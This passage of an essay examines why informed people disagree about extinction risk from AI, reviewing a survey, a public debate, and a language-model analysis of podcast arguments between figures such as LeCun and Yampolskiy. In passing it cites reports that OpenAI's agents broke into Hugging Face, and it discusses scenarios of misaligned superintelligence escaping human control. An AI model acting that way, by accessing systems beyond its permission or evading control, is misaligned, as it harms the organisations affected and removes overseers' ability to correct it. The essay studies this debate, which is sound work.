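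Worry could also lead to knowledge, since someone who already fears AI will read about it and pick up the vocabulary. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, but they could account for most of the −0.23 correlation. They might have averaged 3.5 on Field's 0-to-4 scale for knowing the term while everyone else averaged 1.2, with an overall standard deviation of 1.3. Given how differently the two groups answered the question about overstated risks, this would produce a correlation of about −0.21 even if knowledge and concern were unrelated among everyone else. The familiarity figures are guesses, but anyone with the data could leave out the safety researchers and recalculate.

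The most concerned participants also knew slightly less about machine learning. If unfamiliarity with AI safety explains why some participants are calm, a skeptic can just as fairly say that unfamiliarity with machine learning explains why others are alarmed. Participants can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half expected advanced AIs to develop self-preservation drives, though most were unfamiliar with the term for the argument that they would. Familiarity with the term may partly reflect how much time someone has spent around people who worry about AI.

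An experiment can distinguish between the two directions of causation, and Field's survey included a small one. The survey software randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts to read: a passage by Russell, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment would probably have detected only a very large difference. It also tested only five minutes of reading, which is far less than an education in AI safety.

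The Harvard event in March 2026 had a clearer effect. Nate Soares gave a short talk on why advanced AI threatens extinction, and the physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. The group's average estimate rose by 12 percentage points. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. So hearing the case can make newcomers more worried, at least in the short term. But Soares co-wrote the paper, people may have felt some pressure to agree with him, and a persuasive skeptic might have moved the same newcomers in the other direction.

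The answers from before the talk are more relevant to Field's claim. People who knew a lot about AI risk gave estimates about as high as people who knew little, so knowledge didn't explain who in this audience was worried. It may explain who is worried among researchers, who didn't choose their profession out of interest in extinction. Still, ignorance is a poor explanation for the views of the best-known skeptics, such as LeCun, who debated instrumental convergence with Russell in 2019.

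### Five kinds of premise

People who know the arguments and still disagree must reject some of each other's premises. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find out which ones by using language models to analyze almost all of the first 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, whose guests often talk for two or three hours. The models summarized what each guest had said about AI, then identified the guest's conclusions and the premises behind each one, including unstated ones.

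Koçak and her colleagues sort premises into five kinds. In the table, the last two columns are for the debate about existential risk.

| Kind of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal: what leads to what | Good AI systems can counter rogue ones (LeCun) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast: what will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually (LeCun) | 10.7% | 25.7% |
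| Factual: what is or was the case | No complex software has ever stayed free of bugs (Yampolskiy) | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative: what is good or bad | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof (Andreessen) | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional: what a term covers | Permanent control of superintelligence amounts to a perpetual safety machine (Yampolskiy) | 5.5% | 4.0% |

The models paired each of 87 optimistic conclusions with each of 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same person. Many of the resulting 9,182 pairs were between people who had never spoken to each other. The models classified 82% of the pairs as conclusions that one person could not hold together. They then searched for premises that contradicted each other. A contradiction counted as a root unless settling another one would make it disappear.

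About two-thirds of the roots of disagreement were causal claims or forecasts. Guests mentioned facts more often than anything else, but facts were seldom the root of a disagreement. Forecasts made up about a tenth of the premises and a quarter of the roots. That gap is unlikely to be chance, even allowing for all 9,182 pairs drawing on the same 193 conclusions.

Disagreements about values were fairly rare. Guests may not have mentioned their values, since people don't usually bother to say that extinction would be bad, but the models were supposed to fill in unstated values. The same method can also find such disagreements when they exist, since it traced 29.6% of the roots to values in the podcast's debate about AI companions.

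Koçak and colleagues also grouped the causal arguments on each side. The most common pessimistic argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for people. Optimists replied that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, or that machines lack dangerous drives because people, not evolution, design them. This split resembles Field's division between agents and tools, although the two studies had different participants and used very different methods.

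### LeCun against Yampolskiy

The study's main example is a comparison of Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who appeared on separate episodes. LeCun expects gradual progress. He says engineers will first build something as smart as a cat and will add guardrails as systems improve, much as they made jet engines safe by refining them over decades. He also expects many groups to have AI, so people can use good systems against any that go rogue. He adds that new technologies have always led to countermeasures.

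Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, even as it changes itself and malicious people interfere with it. He adds that there would be no second chance if a failure caused extinction.

The models found seven contradictions between them, of which three were roots:

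- Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? (forecast)
- Can good AI systems make a catastrophic failure recoverable? (causal)
- Does the history of countermeasures apply to a danger that allows no second chance? (factual)

The other four depend on the forecast. For instance, if LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed on how fast AI will improve, they would probably also agree on whether it is more like a jet engine or a perpetual motion machine.

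This classification of a long argument is useful, because anyone hoping to change either man's mind could start from these three questions, but it is debatable. Whether history applies to future AI isn't simply a fact about the present. The two conclusions also don't strictly contradict each other. Someone could agree with Yampolskiy that nobody can guarantee permanent safety and with LeCun that the danger is manageable, just as the danger of flying is manageable although nobody can guarantee that airliners won't crash. Whether we need a guarantee depends partly on how much risk of extinction people should accept, which is a question of values that the models didn't list.

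### How far to trust the models' coding

Two doctoral students checked the extraction of premises. They worked through 30 of the summaries themselves, then reviewed what the models had produced from them. In the first round, at least one student had reservations about 11 of 109 chains of premises. After Koçak and her colleagues revised the method, both students accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation and found nothing invented. But the students compared the chains with summaries that models had written, so they wouldn't have noticed anything the summaries left out. They also didn't check the comparison of pairs, which produced the percentages for root disagreements.

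The only published check on that stage is whether the models agreed with one another. Two models worked separately and a third made the final decision. In 74% of cases on existential risk, the first two had both found the conflict that the third settled on, and in 60% they had placed it in exactly the same premises. When they matched, they agreed on the kind of conflict 85% of the time.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between people, because models learn from much of the same text. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the AI Impacts question about extinction. Their answers had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 among AI researchers, and 88% of the answers named loss of control as the most likely cause. Kauk thinks the answers probably echo what people have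 written, including surveys of experts, rather than reflect independent judgments. If models have learned a standard version of the debate, they may read it into a guest's vaguer remarks.

That danger is greatest for unstated premises. Across the whole podcast, the models inferred about a third of the causal premises but only 5% of the forecasts. So the finding that people disagree over forecasts is probably more reliable than the finding that they disagree over causes.

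Another limitation is that Fridman chose the guests, and many aren't AI researchers. The speakers on existential risk include the broadcaster Tucker Carlson and the film director Alex Garland. The episodes also run from 2018 to 2026, so the models may have compared a forecast from before ChatGPT with one from long after it. This could make two people who would agree today appear to disagree about the future. But the eight-week debate, which used real conversations and no language models to find the cruxes, also traced most of the disagreement to expectations about the future.

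### Why forecasts leave room for motives

Koçak and colleagues write that they "make no claims about why speakers make the arguments they do", and that what people say may differ from the private reasoning that led them to an opinion. Bengio's 2019 remark that dangerous machines were "not for tomorrow" illustrates the difference. The models would presumably have recorded it as a forecast. If he is right that he was hiding behind it, that record would have been accurate but would have missed an important cause.

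The podcast data contain a hint of other causes. Across all topics, guests from industry were less likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions about AI. For technical people in industry, the odds of a pessimistic conclusion rather than a neutral one were about 55% lower. Yet optimists and pessimists used much the same mix of premises when they discussed the same topic. Pay, or differences in who goes into industry, could therefore affect which side people take without affecting the kinds of reasons they give.

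The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that motivated reasoning has limits, because people tend to reach the conclusions they want only when they can find reasons that seem good to them. A researcher who would like AI to be safe can't easily convince himself that OpenAI's agents never broke into Hugging Face, because anyone can show him the reports. He can much more easily convince himself that companies will have fixed such problems by 2035, because nobody can prove him wrong before then and he can cite many cases of engineers solving hard problems. Causal claims about superintelligence are also hard to disprove, since nobody has ever tested a good superintelligence against a rogue one.

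Small preferences can also produce a large disagreement. Suppose a reasonable person could, on the evidence, put the chance that AI outruns its safeguards anywhere from 10% to 60%, and the chance that the resulting failure is beyond repair anywhere in the same range. Someone who chooses the most comforting figure both times puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% (10% × 10%), while someone who chooses the most frightening figure both times puts it at 36% (60% × 60%). Neither has denied a known fact, and either could have a motive for leaning the way they do.

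So we would expect disagreement to concentrate in forecasts and causal claims whether people are sincere or motivated. The podcast study counts against the idea that one side is ignoring plain facts, but it can't settle whether the stated arguments explain everyone's views, one of the four tests for a psychological explanation. Field's results can't settle this either. People who wanted AI better than the best human scientists "soon" agreed moderately that we can always turn AI off (3.4 on average), while those who never wanted it disagreed (1.8). The first group's belief that AI is controllable may be a reason they want it or a result of wanting it.

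### Nielsen's explanation

Michael Nielsen thinks well-informed people can disagree this much without any hidden motive. The scenarios for catastrophe rest partly on rules of thumb and on toy models, which are deliberately simplified pictures of how the world works. Some people, including Nielsen, think such reasoning justifies deep concern, while others want direct evidence before they are persuaded. He calls these "differing thresholds for conviction".

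He draws a parallel with climate science in the early twentieth century. The Swedish scientists Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about whether carbon dioxide from human activity could warm the planet, because they trusted different toy models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and the modern consensus came decades after that. The example shows that able scientists can disagree completely when the evidence is thin. But better models may not bring similar agreement about AI, because a superintelligent machine might do things that no model could predict.

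The podcast study has trouble detecting disagreements about what counts as good enough evidence, because none of its five kinds of premise covers them. When the models compared the investor Marc Andreessen with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one root of their disagreement was whether arguments for existential risk make any testable claims, which the models labeled factual. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't separate disputes about the world from disputes about what justifies a belief. Some of the disagreements it counts as factual or causal may therefore be differences in how much evidence people require.

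Nielsen also thinks many people argue about the wrong premise. Because they find it implausible that machines would escape human control, they dismiss the whole risk. But a perfectly obedient machine could still help a doomsday cult to design a virus. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about an apocalypse in the 1990s, and police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people. If he is right, the view of AI as a controllable tool doesn't justify calm, and Field's two groups could settle whether AI will have goals of its own and still disagree about the danger. (LeCun does answer this argument separately. He says that building a biological weapon takes practical expertise that a language model can't supply.)

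Motives may still affect how much evidence a person demands, though. Someone might demand direct proof that AI could cause a catastrophe but accept a rising line on a graph as proof that it will cure cancer, and someone else might do the reverse. Nielsen calls self-interest too glib as the main explanation, but he allows for motives later in the same talk. He says that people avoid the subject because mass death is unpleasant to think about, and that "capital reshapes people" by aligning their beliefs with corporate interests. He uses this mostly to explain why skeptics dismiss the danger, although he also says that researchers who try to make AI safe are well paid for work that speeds it up.

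Nielsen gives more weight to experience. He once had a long e-mail exchange with an acquaintance he greatly respects about whether some cheap, easily made technology could end humanity. Nielsen thought it likely and his acquaintance thought it extremely unlikely, but neither could prove their case because the question is too far from existing evidence. He attributes their different hunches to different kinds of expertise. If this is generally true, people's views should vary by field even when they share an employer and have read the same arguments. For example, computer security specialists, who often see safeguards fail, might be more worried than people who design chips. Scientists' views of nuclear waste did vary by field, but nobody seems to have made the comparison for AI.
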